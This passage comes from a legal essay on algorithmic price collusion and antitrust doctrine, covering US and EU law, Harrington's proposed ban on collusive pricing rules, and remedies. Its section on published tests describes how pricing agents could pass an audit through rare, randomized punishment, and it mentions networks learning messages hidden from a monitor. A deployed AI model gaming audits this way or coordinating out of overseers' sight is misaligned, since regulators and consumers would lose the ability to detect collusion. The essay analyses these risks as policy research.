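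The assumption is reasonable for the first few months but becomes less so with time. A manager who follows the research on pricing agents, or studies her own firm's price history, may come to expect that prices will stay high as long as neither firm changes its software. If the rival's manager expects the same, the two managers have much the same mutual understanding as the two petrol station owners.

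A manager who keeps a pricing agent because she expects the rival's agent to hold its price is still acting lawfully under Section 1. Judge Posner wrote that a firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", provided it has not communicated with them about it, and the manager is doing something very similar. Her knowledge moves the case from the "digital eye" scenario toward the "predictable agent" scenario, but it is not an agreement.

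Ezrachi and Stucke ask whether executives are liable if they know that their profit-seeking software will probably lead to collusion. They answer "perhaps", if the evidence of anticompetitive intent is very strong. Their example is Athena Capital Research, a trading firm that used an algorithm called Gravy to push the closing prices of thousands of stocks in its favor. Its employees wrote in emails about "owning the game". Athena paid a $1 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014 without admitting guilt.

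The example shows that emails can prove what a firm wanted from an algorithm. But Athena was accused of manipulating the market alone, so the case did not depend on an agreement with a competitor. Under Section 1, a bookseller's equally frank email about her agent would prove a motive, which is weak evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers.

Plaintiffs might do better to look for an agreement to adopt the software. Ezrachi and Stucke note that it may be easier to prove that competitors agreed to use certain algorithms than that they agreed on prices. A court would probably judge such an agreement under the rule of reason, which is slow, expensive and unpredictable. Still, if two managers assured each other that they would both keep their agents running, a plaintiff would have the communication that Harrington's example lacks.

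### Whether a program can understand

A company is liable for the acts of its employees. A federal appeals court held in 1983 that this applies to antitrust crimes even when the employee disobeyed express instructions. Harrington considers whether a company might be liable for its software in the same way. He thinks someone or something in the firm would have to make what the law defines as an agreement. If the managers did not, liability would depend on whether a program can take part in a "meeting of minds".

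To argue that it can't, he cites the Chinese Room argument, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with Chinese symbols and instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person inside follows the instructions to pass out correct answers. To them, he seems to understand Chinese, but he does not understand a word of it. Searle concludes that following formal rules, which is all a computer does, is not enough for understanding. On this view, two pricing agents can exchange data and arrive at coordinated prices without understanding that they are restricting competition.

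Harrington adds that a *mutual* understanding requires more than two separate ones. Firm A's agent would have to understand that firm B's agent is pricing high because it expects A's agent to price high too. This requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental processes like one's own to someone else. He allows that the step from understanding to mutual understanding may not be large, since one program can read another's code as a file. But he doubts that any such argument would convince a court.

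Philosophers have disputed Searle's argument since it appeared. A common reply is that the man is only one component, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out, and wrote that a computer that simulates digestion can't digest beer and pizza.

Courts are unlikely to settle this dispute, and they may not need to. They cannot observe understanding in people either, so they infer it from what people say and do. A court that used the same method for software would treat an agent as understanding its rival if the agent functioned as though it did.

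Searle's argument would also exempt too much conduct from cartel law. Suppose the two booksellers' agents emailed each other offers to fix prices and kept to the resulting deal without their owners' knowledge. If programs cannot understand anything, the agents had no meeting of minds, and the owners made no agreement either. Yet Harrington himself says that agents which coordinate through arbitrary messages do not comply with the Sherman Act. To condemn this conduct, a court would have to accept that a program can make an agreement without understanding it in Searle's sense, or hold the owners responsible on some other basis.

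Harrington's conclusion does not depend on Searle's argument. Even if the agents understood everything a human pricing manager would, including each other's expectations, they would be in the same position as two human managers who watch each other's prices and anticipate each other's responses. American courts allow this as long as the managers do not communicate, so the booksellers would still be protected.

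### Agents that write out their reasoning

The learning agents Harrington had in mind are simple. In his two-price game, one standard type of agent stores eight numbers, which estimate how well each price performs after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous period. None of those numbers describes a rival's thinking, and it is easy to doubt that such an agent understands anything.

A firm can now give the same job to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it sets a price. The model might write that the rival will probably match an increase, that a cut would start a price war, and that the rival's software has probably reached the same conclusion. This reads like the theory of mind that Harrington thought programs would need. It would be harder for a lawyer to deny that such an agent functioned as if it understood its rival.

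Investigators would also have the text as a record, made at the time, of why a price went up, which they rarely get from human managers. The record might be incomplete or inaccurate about what produced the price, so a court would have to weigh it like other evidence. But even an accurate record of this kind would describe lawful conduct, because reasoning that a rival never sees is not communication with that rival. Similarly, if a manager wrote in her diary that she expected her competitor to follow a price rise, the diary would show only that she had thought about the competitor.

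The assumption that agents see and post only market data is harder to maintain for language models. A model that can write product descriptions, answer customers or send email can also write to a competitor's model, so its owner would have to restrict and monitor these channels for Harrington's argument to apply. If the firms' agents could read each other's reasoning, each firm would be disclosing its pricing plans to the other, and the case would look much more like the airlines'.

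### Responsibility for what software does

Some lawyers and officials think this approach lets firms off too easily. Harrington quotes Gosselin and colleagues (2017), who argue that a firm cannot defend itself by saying its algorithm learned anticompetitive behavior without the firm's knowledge. They reason that software is always the product of its programmers, who could have programmed it to comply with the Sherman Act.

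Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, similarly said in a speech in Germany on March 16, 2017 that companies "can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program", according to Agence Europe's *Commission expresses concern at possible role of algorithms in facilitating hotels*. Out-Law's *Use of algorithms must respect competition rules, says EU competition official* reports that Johannes Laitenberger, her department's director-general, later endorsed her call for "antitrust compliance by design".

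These statements are persuasive about who should answer for a violation, but they do not establish that independent agents commit one. Vestager's example was the poster sellers, whose managers had made an agreement before the software carried it out. Out-Law reports that in the same speech she called a meeting of minds between automated systems "still science fiction", although she added that software was well able to collude in other ways. Harrington similarly answers Gosselin and colleagues that programming an agent to comply with the Sherman Act means stopping it from communicating in ways that the law forbids to human managers, and that coordination through prices is not one of them.

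The US Justice Department took much the same position in a 2017 note that Harrington quotes. It wrote that firms that independently adopt the same or similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to be liable, even if this makes them more likely to take one another into account when setting prices.

Brambilla examines how the EU's own rules for attributing conduct to a firm might apply to algorithms. She rejects holding the algorithm itself liable, since it cannot pay a fine or respond to the European Commission's charges. Her more promising suggestion is to treat it like an employee. Under EU case law, a firm can be liable for the act of a person authorized to act for it, even if its senior managers knew nothing about the act. A firm that authorizes an algorithm to set prices might likewise be liable for its decisions, however autonomous the algorithm is. But the law has so far treated only human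 beings as employees.

An outside developer is harder to hold liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that a consultancy could be liable for helping to run a cartel in a market where it did not itself compete. But the consultancy had to intend to contribute to the cartel's aims, and it had to either know what the members were doing or be able to foresee it and accept the risk. A developer who knows that its product tends to coordinate might meet the foresight requirement, but there would still have to be a cartel for it to contribute to. A product liability claim would also be difficult, because software designed to maximize profit is hard to call defective when it does so.

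Attributing an agent's conduct to its firm therefore leaves the main question open. If the agent is an employee, the firm is responsible for what the employee did, and the booksellers' agents watched a competitor's prices and responded to them.

### What counts as contact in Europe

Article 101 might still reach further than Section 1, because it covers concerted practices as well as agreements. The EU Court of Justice set out the rules in *Suiker Unie* (1975) and restated them in *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009). Each firm must decide independently how to behave in the market. It may "adapt [itself] intelligently" to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans, if the object or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition.

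In *T-Mobile*, the court held that a single meeting can be enough for firms to concert their plans. Representatives of the five Dutch mobile phone operators had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the standard commission they paid dealers for selling subscriptions. If firms concert their plans and stay in the market, courts presume that they used what they learned unless the firms prove otherwise. An authority does not need to show that consumer prices rose. The court left the Dutch judges to decide whether the information exchanged could have removed the operators' uncertainty about one another's plans.

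The booksellers have not met, so an authority would have to treat their published prices as the contact. The main obstacle is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually called *Wood Pulp*. The Commission had found that forty wood pulp producers and three of their trade associations had concerted on prices. The court held that announcing prices to customers is not in itself a concerted practice, because it does not reduce a firm's uncertainty about its competitors. A firm that announces a price cannot be sure what the others will do.

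That reasoning applies less well to learning agents than to pulp producers. An agent that has seen its rival match every price increase within a minute can be fairly confident that the rival will match the next one. But it gained this confidence by observation, and a firm's right to adapt intelligently to its competitors' conduct includes conduct it anticipates.

*Wood Pulp* also limits what an authority can prove from prices, because parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation for it. The booksellers would argue that each agent learned separately that high prices are profitable. Better evidence that agents can learn this on their own would strengthen that defense.

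### The gap in Article 101

Brambilla accepts that coordination by independent learning agents falls outside Article 101 as courts now read it, and reports that no EU or national authority has penalized it. She calls this a gap and argues that courts could close it by reading the article in light of its purpose, which is to protect competition and consumers.

Her economic argument is that the law tolerates tacit coordination because it results naturally from having few sellers. Ogilvie-Thompson illustrates why the number of sellers matters. If one of 100 equal firms increases its market share by a fifth, each rival loses only about 0.2 percent of its own share and may not bother to respond. If there are three firms, each rival loses 10 percent. Brambilla argues that fast, constant monitoring by algorithms may sustain high prices even in markets with many sellers, where the usual reason for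 tolerating coordination does not apply. This is a good reason to reconsider the law if agents turn out to coordinate in such markets.

Her legal argument is less convincing. She proposes that algorithms have indirect contact when they can observe one another's behavior, since information about a competitor's current actions can be strategically important. An agent that responds by aligning its prices would count as having accepted the information. But by that reasoning, a shop that displays a price in its window is in contact with the shop across the street, and accepts the other shop's information whenever it matches a price. This would leave little of the right to adapt intelligently, and the court would have to depart from *Wood Pulp*.

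The definition also requires firms to substitute cooperation for competition "knowingly". Brambilla admits that this is hard to apply to software, and suggests that an agent meets the requirement when it recognizes coordination as the best way to reach its goal. A court might avoid the problem by looking at the managers instead. If they knew what their agents were doing and left them running, the court could find that the firms acted knowingly. It would still have to identify some contact between the firms other than their published prices.

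## The view that tacit coordination should count as an agreement

Some lawyers accept Harrington's account of how the booksellers' agents behave but think cartel law already covers that behavior. In their view, firms that reach a mutual understanding through their conduct have made an agreement, so Congress does not need to pass a new statute. Courts would only have to drop an exemption they created for practical reasons that no longer hold when software sets the price. The argument began in the 1960s as a dispute about human managers.

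### Turner, Posner and the lost dog

Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended the exemption for tacit coordination in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1962. A seller with a hundred competitors charges whatever price earns it the most, given its costs and its customers. Turner reasoned that a seller with two competitors does the same, but also considers how those two will react. He saw no sense in calling this seller a conspirator when it was acting as rationally as the first.

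Turner objected to the consequences of courts treating interdependent pricing as an "agreement", but he did not claim that the word excludes it. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) quotes his concession that people can signify agreement by actions as well as by words. Both that paper and Davis and Reddy's *AI and Interdependent Pricing* (2020) quote his conclusion that firms which merely take their rivals' probable reactions into account "should not be held unlawful conspirators".

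Richard Posner, then a law professor, answered him in 1969 with a comparison from contract law. If someone advertises a $10 reward for a lost dog, whoever returns the dog accepts the offer and can claim the money, even if they have never spoken to the owner. Posner argued that a seller likewise makes an offer by restricting its output to raise the price, and that its rivals accept by restricting theirs. On this theory, the two petrol station owners who learned to follow each other's signs have an agreement.

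Posner did not count every parallel price rise as an agreement. Manufacturers that all pass on the higher cost of a raw material have not moved from a competitive price to a monopoly price, so they have not restrained trade. This exception shows a weakness in the comparison with an advertisement for a lost dog. The advertisement states its terms, but a rival who sees a higher price has to guess whether it is an offer or just reflects higher costs, and a court later has to make the same guess.

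Posner eventually changed his mind. According to Panner (2018), Posner had once thought a remedy would be easier to find than Turner did, but later decided that Turner had been right. In a 2014 review, which Davis and Reddy discuss, Posner asked what a law-abiding firm should do if matching its rivals' high price is most profitable. The law could hardly require it to charge its costs plus a fixed margin. He added that a newcomer that charged the going price might be prosecuted as a tacit colluder, so a ban on tacit collusion could even discourage firms from entering the market. The following year he wrote the *Text Messaging* opinion, which held that collusion without agreement is lawful.

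### Kaplow and the paradox of proof

*Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (Kaplow, 2013), the book that Posner was reviewing, makes the fullest case for Posner's earlier position. It argues that the law should address coordinated price increases directly. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, said in an interview for Harvard Law School's *Fixing Price Fixing* that policy should depend on "whether socially bad things are happening". He finds support in Section 1, which covers any "combination in the form of trust or otherwise", because "or otherwise" suggests that the form of the combination does not matter.

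Kaplow also argues that the agreement requirement protects the wrong defendants. Silent coordination is easiest, and probably does the most harm, in markets with few sellers. But when customers sue in such a market, the sellers can argue that they didn't need to conspire because they could raise prices just by watching one another. Kaplow calls this the paradox of proof, and the four mobile carriers in *Text Messaging* benefited from it. Davis and Reddy point out that under Kaplow's rule, sellers who made this defense would be admitting a violation.

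This is a serious criticism of the present law, but it does not show that courts could administer the alternative. Kaplow calls his own policy conclusion "quite tentative".

### Breyer's objection and its exception

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge in Boston, gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (Breyer 1988). The case involved a group of manufacturers that sold nearly identical pipe couplings and published identical price lists because each copied the industry leader's. Breyer thought each firm, acting alone, had good reason to do so. A firm that charged more than the leader might lose customers, and one that charged less might only cause the others to match it, reducing everyone's profits.

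Breyer wrote that this kind of pricing is undesirable, but that courts allow it because "it is close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". He asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

Each order the court might issue has a problem. If the court told the firm to charge less, it would have to name a price and revise it whenever costs changed, as a price regulator does. If it told the firm to ignore its rivals, the manager could not obey, because she cannot forget that they will match a price cut. Nor could anyone check whether she had tried. A court might instead forbid firms to display prices, but customers need to see them. Sethi recalls a later case in which petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices.

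Breyer went on to describe a practice that authorities had managed to forbid, "basing-point" pricing, in which every seller charges for freight as if its goods had come from one fixed place, such as Chicago, wherever its factory is. Sellers can then easily work out what a rival should be charging any customer, so discounts are hard to hide. The FTC prohibited the practice even where an industry had drifted into it without an agreement. Breyer explained that agencies believed they could devise a suitable remedy, because they could order sellers to stop calculating freight this way and still leave them free to choose their prices.

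His objection therefore has less force when coordination depends on a practice that a firm can give up. But the precedent only partly supports treating tacit coordination as an agreement. The FTC can act under its own statute, which does not require an agreement, so its success with basing points does not show that Section 1 covers firms that adopt such a practice independently.

### An algorithm as something a court can change

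Sethi argues that tacit collusion is already joint action that restrains trade, and that courts tolerate it only because forbidding it would do more harm than good. The Supreme Court still says that a "tacit" agreement can violate Section 1, but insists that mere interdependence is lawful. Page's *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* tries to reconcile these positions. Sethi adopts Page's answer that firms make a tacit agreement when they coordinate by means that have no significant benefit and that courts can regulate in practice.

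One of Sethi's examples is *United States v. Foley* (1979). At a private dinner, a Washington real estate broker announced to his competitors that he would raise his commission from 6 to 7 percent and that he did not care what they did. Several of them then raised theirs too. Nobody at the dinner had promised anything, but the announcement gave customers no information, and a court could forbid such announcements without setting anyone's commission.

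Sethi argues that choosing a collusive pricing algorithm is an avoidable act. If the owners of two petrol stations bought binoculars to read each other's signs, a court could not sensibly ban the binoculars, because the owners could also use them to compete. An algorithm differs from binoculars because it contains a rule for responding to what it observes. A court could order the firm to remove a collusive rule, or to retrain or replace the software, and the firm would still choose its own prices.

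According to the FTC's case against Amazon, the company used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict whether the cheapest rival store would follow a price increase. Amazon raised its price when Nessie predicted that the rival would follow, and reversed the increase if the rival did not. The FTC alleges that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and that Amazon switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. If Amazon could keep selling goods with Nessie off, a court could presumably order Amazon to turn it off.

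*New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (Fisher, 2026) proposes a similar remedy for software that competitors share. David Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute (a nonprofit that promotes competition), thinks courts should be more willing to find tacit agreements and should prohibit competitors from sharing pricing tools that raise market prices above the competitive level. A court can enforce that prohibition by ending the firms' contracts with the vendor. The prohibition would not help the booksellers' customers, because each bookseller has its own agent rather than a shared tool.

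### Retraining an agent that learned to coordinate

Sethi recognizes that learning agents need a different remedy from Nessie. These agents contain no single line of code that a court could order a firm to delete, and if a firm discarded one collusive agent, its replacement might learn the same strategy. Sethi therefore suggests changing how firms train them. A firm could build a penalty into the agent's goal, so that strategies resembling reward and punishment score worse. Or it could limit the agent's memory by withholding rivals' past prices, so that the agent can't retaliate for being undercut.

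The memory limit would have to be very strict. Sethi would still let an agent respond to a rival's "current or recent prices", but in Harrington's two-price game one period of memory is enough to sustain collusion. Suppose both firms start with the high price and then follow the rule "price high if we both priced high last time, and otherwise price low". If either firm undercuts once, both then price low for ever, which is the permanent punishment that sustains the high price.

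Withholding even the last price might not work either. A firm that prices high in that game earns 4 if its rival does the same and 1 if its rival undercuts it, so an agent can deduce the rival's price from its own profit. Real profits are noisier, but a sudden loss of sales still suggests that a rival has cut its price. An agent that could not detect a rival's price cut also could not respond by cutting its own price, which it must do to compete. The penalty avoids this problem only if the firm can recognize a collusive strategy during training.

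### Evidence, notice and ordinary price matching

Any of these orders requires evidence of the rule the agent follows. Experts can read a rule that a programmer wrote, but for a learning agent they would have to run a copy and observe how it responds to events such as a rival's price cut. Davis and Reddy suggest requiring firms to keep records of their software's decisions, and allowing courts to draw an unfavorable conclusion about firms that don't.

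Firms also need to know in advance what the law forbids. A manager who orders something like Nessie knows what it is for, but Harrington's bookseller cannot predict what her agent will learn. Sethi answers that liability would give firms a reason to audit their software, just as liability for employees gives them a reason to train staff. But an audit before launch may not reveal whether an agent will coordinate, because that may depend on the rival's agent, which the firm does not have. A fair rule would probably have to give firms time to correct an agent after they see how it behaves in the market.

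The severity of the penalty affects how much warning firms should get. Neither proposal would apply cartel law in full. Sethi recommends a "quick look" version of the rule of reason, under which a firm must justify its algorithm once there is evidence that it is collusive. Davis and Reddy propose only civil liability and would rely mainly on damages, which are three times the customers' loss in American antitrust cases. Damages partly avoid Breyer's objection, since the court does not have to tell the firm how to price. The court must still estimate what the competitive price would have been, but Davis and Reddy note that plaintiffs already have to prove their losses in ordinary cartel cases.

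Exempting ordinary price matching is harder. Sethi would have experts look for code that makes a firm's price depend on a rival's. He treats a rule such as "charge 0.998 times the rival's price" as an unambiguous example of collusion. By that test, GB eye's software was collusive even before the company added its special rule for Trod, when it was competing on price by charging 25 pence less than the cheapest competitor. Sethi also describes two Amazon booksellers whose algorithms drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. One charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.99830 times the first's, so the price rose by about 27 percent with each full round. Both rules depended on the rival's price, but the result was a malfunction rather than a successful cartel, because no customer would pay that much.

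A court would need to do more than permit software that matches price cuts and forbid software that follows increases. The FTC's complaint alleges that Amazon also had an algorithm that never cut prices first but instantly matched rivals' discounts, and that Walmart responded by withdrawing discounts on hundreds of thousands of products. Matching a discount gives Amazon's customers a lower price today but may discourage the next discount, so a court would have to examine the software's effects over time.

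Davis and Reddy suggest that a firm can protect itself simply by charging noticeably less than its rivals, because customers are unlikely to sue the one seller that cut its price. This answers Posner's question about what a law-abiding firm should do, at least when prices are far above the competitive level. When prices are only slightly above it, Davis and Reddy expect few suits because the overcharge would be too hard to prove.

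Davis and Reddy are less confident about confining the rule to software. Firms could have an employee approve each price and then claim the more lenient treatment the law gives people. They therefore suggest that courts may eventually have to forbid interdependent pricing by people as well. Breyer's objection would then apply again, because a court cannot order that a manager be retrained to ignore her rivals or replaced with a version of herself that does.

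### Hovenkamp's focus on what people agreed

Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of a leading antitrust treatise, takes a narrower position in a 2026 essay. He regards software as an ideal cartel manager because it can calculate the cartel price accurately and update it as new data arrive. The Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who must make it, so each seller's agreement with a software vendor can be enough even if the sellers never communicate with one another.

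Hovenkamp argues that sellers who promise to send their data to a vendor in return for market information have an information exchange, which is often lawful, but that they have a price-fixing conspiracy if each also commits to charging the price the vendor recommends. He thinks the landlords who used RealPage formed such a conspiracy and that the Ninth Circuit was wrong in *Gibson*, where the hotels usually followed the recommendations and could have the software upload them automatically.

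The distinction is less clear in practice than in the essay. Hovenkamp quotes the *RealPage* trial court's description of landlords who agreed to set prices "based on a pool" of competitors' data, which is not quite a commitment to charge the recommended rent. Sethi reports that the same court declined to treat the arrangement as illegal per se.

Hovenkamp does not extend liability to agents that coordinate on their own. He writes that algorithmic collusion "requires human participation as well", and that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. The two booksellers' managers made no agreement with each other, and they may have bought their agents from different vendors.

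### How far courts have gone

In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court accepted that firms can join a conspiracy by their conduct. A cinema chain had written to several film distributors demanding that they make rival cinemas raise their admission prices. The letter named all the recipients, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same demand. The Court held that the distributors had joined a conspiracy because they took part knowing that the chain had invited joint action. Posner thought this reasoning broad enough to cover firms that raise prices with no overt communication, although the letter in this case was an overt communication.

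Courts have since applied similar reasoning to shared software. Trial judges let the private suits proceed against RealPage and against MultiPlan, which recommends payment rates to health insurers, largely because competitors had supplied confidential data to a common vendor. A trial judge dismissed *Cornish-Adebiyi*, but the Third Circuit revived it in July 2026, partly because the hotels had allegedly supplied confidential data. Sethi welcomes the RealPage and MultiPlan rulings but thinks the emphasis on data is a mistake, because a vendor can coordinate its clients' prices using each client's own sales figures and the public prices of that client's rivals.

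Judges have not accepted that a firm enters an agreement merely by following a rival's price, or by choosing software that does so. In September 2024 the court hearing the Amazon case allowed the claim about Nessie to continue, but it treated Nessie as one company's conduct and relied on the FTC Act and on allegations that Amazon had an anticompetitive purpose. Sethi considers relying on these unnecessary because Section 1 already applies under the tacit-agreement theory.

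No court has yet tested the theory on separately owned learning agents. A plaintiff suing the booksellers would have to argue that each bookseller's choice of software was an avoidable act, like the broker's announcement in *Foley*. But the broker's competitors heard him at the dinner, whereas each bookseller chose her agent without telling the other.

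## The view that pricing algorithms themselves should be regulated

Harrington believes that the two booksellers are acting lawfully and that the law should change. He would keep the current meaning of "agreement" and add a separate ban on certain kinds of pricing software, so a plaintiff would not have to show an agreement. Other writers would regulate the software through the FTC Act or the law of negligence, and several US states have passed their own statutes.

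### A ban on certain pricing rules

Courts punish communication between firms partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy. Harrington argues that a pricing algorithm's strategy, by contrast, is "in principle, observable". An investigator can inspect the program, or run it and record how it responds to a rival's prices. The law could then prohibit the collusive strategy itself, instead of the communication that leads human managers to adopt one.

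The ban would apply per se, so a firm would be liable if its algorithm had a prohibited property, whatever its managers knew and however reasonable its prices. Such a rule is easy to write for the two-price game. It would prohibit any algorithm whose price depends on the rival's past prices, because every algorithm that sustains the high price in that game relies on them. An agent could still price high in every period regardless of its rival, but the rival would undercut it and leave it with a profit of 1.

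Harrington does not suggest this rule for real markets, where firms must watch their rivals to compete, and instead proposes a research program to find a better one. Researchers would simulate markets in which learning agents sometimes collude and sometimes compete, and look for properties that only the collusive pricing rules have. They would then rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden, to check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay the same.

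One objection is that firms mostly buy pricing software to price better, and a ban might take that benefit away. Truth on the Market's *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) raises this objection to the RealPage settlement and adds that the new state laws go even further. Harrington answers that the benefits come from estimating demand, finding the best price for current conditions, changing it quickly and tailoring it to the customer. None of these requires a firm to influence what its rivals charge next. Some of them hinder collusion, since an agent that keeps experimenting with its price is hard to coordinate with, and rivals cannot easily monitor prices that differ between customers.

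Harrington calls for more rigorous study before anyone relies on this answer. It is weakest when one action can serve two purposes. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* that an agent may raise its price to invite a rival to follow, or to find out whether customers will pay more. Harrington would call the agent collusive if the increase depends on the rival's matching it. But the booksellers sell identical books, so customers will accept a higher price from one only if the other charges it too. An agent that was only testing demand would therefore also abandon the increase unless its rival followed.

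### How often the ban would catch the wrong algorithm

Any definition of the prohibited set will miss some collusive algorithms and include some competitive ones, and tests will misclassify others. Harrington measures how well a definition separates the two groups with a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(prohibited, given that the algorithm is collusive) / Pr(prohibited, given that it is competitive).

Suppose a rule catches 80 percent of collusive algorithms and 5 percent of competitive ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. If one algorithm in ten is collusive, then out of 10,000 algorithms the rule catches 800 of the 1,000 collusive ones and 450 of the 9,000 competitive ones. Of the 1,250 it catches, 64 percent are collusive.

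That percentage depends heavily on how common collusion is, even though the rule stays the same:

| Share of algorithms that are collusive | Collusive ones caught, per 10,000 tested | Competitive ones caught, per 10,000 tested | Share of those caught that are collusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

If only one algorithm in a hundred is collusive, about six out of seven firms that the rule catches are innocent. To bring the guilty share back to 64 percent, the rule would have to catch collusive algorithms at 176 times the rate of competitive ones, up from 16 times. If it still caught 80 percent of collusive algorithms, it would have to catch fewer than one competitive algorithm in 200.

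These percentages are invented, and the true share of collusive agents is uncertain. An authority could improve its odds by testing only firms whose prices look suspicious, since collusion should be more common among them. Harrington acknowledges that the delay causes a different problem, because an agent keeps learning and the pricing rule that investigators test may no longer be the one that raised suspicion.

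Harrington doesn't recommend making the ratio as high as possible. A very narrow rule that caught 1 percent of collusive algorithms and 0.01 percent of competitive ones would have a ratio of 100, but it would miss nearly all collusion. He also concedes that the approach fails if the properties that help firms collude also make them efficient. The ratio would then be low for every possible rule, and the law would either catch almost nobody or discourage competition.

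### Opaque agents and published tests

An investigator can work out a simple learning agent's pricing rule from the numbers it stores, but the inner workings of a deep neural network reveal much less, so investigators would have to run it to classify it.

Harrington thinks a well-defined test would also solve the problem of notice. The bookseller could test her agent at regular intervals, or have the software test itself, and correct it if it failed. This would be fairer to her than holding her liable for a tacit agreement whose boundaries a court will settle later.

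But once a test is published, firms also know exactly what their agents have to pass. Suppose that in the two-price game both agents respond to undercutting by pricing low for ever, but only one time in a hundred. They use a public number that neither controls, such as the last two digits of that day's stock index, to decide whether to punish. Undercutting still gains a firm 2 today, while its expected loss from punishment falls to a hundredth of 2δ/(1 − δ). The high price therefore holds if δ is at least 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Daily repricing puts δ well above that, so even this rare punishment deters undercutting. Yet an investigator who tried twenty separate price cuts on one of these agents would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no punishment.

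Learning agents may never find such a delicate scheme by themselves, but a firm could unintentionally push them toward something like it by retraining every agent that failed the test and keeping the most profitable one that passed. Appel (2024) expects collusion planned by AI to exploit any weakness in statutes, regulations and court rulings, and argues for preventive regulation partly for that reason. An authority could keep some of its test data secret, but firms would then know less about what the law requires.

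### Section 5 and invitations to collude

Harrington accepts that his ban does not fit Section 1. He would treat a collusive pricing algorithm as an "unfair method of competition" under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and thinks the FTC is well placed to enforce the ban because of its experience with online privacy and data security.

Mazumdar, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, bases a different argument on the same section. The FTC already treats an invitation to collude as a violation, even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, whose president had told investors on a call that the company would try not to encroach on its competitor's position and would monitor the competitor's response. In 2010 it acted against U-Haul, whose president had said on a similar call that the company had raised its rates and that competitors should do the same. Both cases ended in consent orders, which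 are settlements that bind the company.

Mazumdar argues that a pricing algorithm can be an announcement of the same kind. If firm B's software bases its price on firm A's, and A's software can work out how, then B has in effect told A what it will do. The FTC would look more closely if the market had few sellers, high barriers to entry, visible prices and frequent price changes. It would then look for plus factors suggesting that the algorithm amounted to an invitation to collude.

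This theory could apply to agents that share neither a vendor nor data, because one firm can issue an invitation alone. But it fits simple software better than learning agents. The booksellers' managers have announced nothing and do not know what their agents will do. To show that algorithms can signal to one another, Mazumdar cites an experiment in which neural networks at Google learned to exchange messages that a third network could not read. But the researchers had trained the networks to do this, so the experiment is weak evidence that pricing agents would do so on their own.

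Even for simple software, the comparison with a company president is strained. Schwartz notes that Amazon and Walmart publish the pricing rules they offer to sellers on their sites, so any competitor can read them. A small seller who picks one from a menu probably isn't trying to invite anyone to collude.

The courts are another obstacle. In 1948, the FTC won a Section 5 case against steel manufacturers over parallel pricing, but Mazumdar reports that it retreated after criticism from Congress and industry. When it tried again in the 1980s, it lost *Boise Cascade* and *Ethyl*. Its actions against invitations to collude have almost all ended in settlements, so judges have seldom ruled on the theory.

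The FTC has also since replaced the 2015 policy statement Harrington relied on, which tied Section 5 closely to the rule of reason. It withdrew that statement in 2021 and adopted a broader one in 2022. Under the new statement, the FTC considers how abusive a practice is and how strongly it tends to harm competition. Strong evidence on one can make up for weak evidence on the other, and the FTC need not prove intent. Schwartz nevertheless thinks a case with no sign of intent would rarely succeed. A case against the booksellers would lack any such sign, because they did not choose their agents in order to coordinate.

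### Liability for careless software

Schwartz would look for negligence instead of intent. He is concerned with ordinary repricing tools, which let a seller choose a competitor to follow, an amount to charge above or below that competitor's price, and a minimum and maximum price. He calls these tools "gullible" because they follow a rival's price upward without checking whether a lower price would earn more.

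Suppose that in Harrington's game, B's software immediately copies A's price. A can no longer undercut B, so it earns 4 if it prices high and 2 if it prices low. It will price high even if it considers only immediate profit. Matching A's price therefore gives A a reason to raise it, though B's owner may believe that matching keeps her own prices low.

Schwartz proposes that firms that use pricing algorithms, and the vendors that supply them, should have a duty of care to make sure the software is not unreasonably prone to follow rivals to supracompetitive prices. He compares this to proposals that would make developers liable for software that hackers can easily take over. A human seller who copies competitors will usually notice when a price becomes absurd, but a simple program won't detect this, and the firm that chose the program should answer for that risk. Schwartz thinks Congress would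 probably have to create the duty. He would have the FTC enforce it, mainly against the marketplaces and vendors that supply the tools, so that it would not have to pursue thousands of small sellers.

Schwartz suggests a narrow standard to give firms clear notice. An algorithm would fail if it reacted to competitors' prices but never checked for deadweight loss, the value lost when a high price drives away customers who would have paid more than the product costs to supply. He believes nearly all repricing tools now available on Amazon and Walmart would fail. That makes the standard easy to apply, but, like Sethi's test, it would also fail software that competes on price, as GB eye's normally did.

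Small sellers might respond by giving up automated pricing or turning to the same few vendors, which would increase the risk of hub-and-spoke coordination. Schwartz expects marketplaces to build better tools because they earn more when their sellers sell more. He admits that greater reliance on shared vendors is a risk but considers it speculative.

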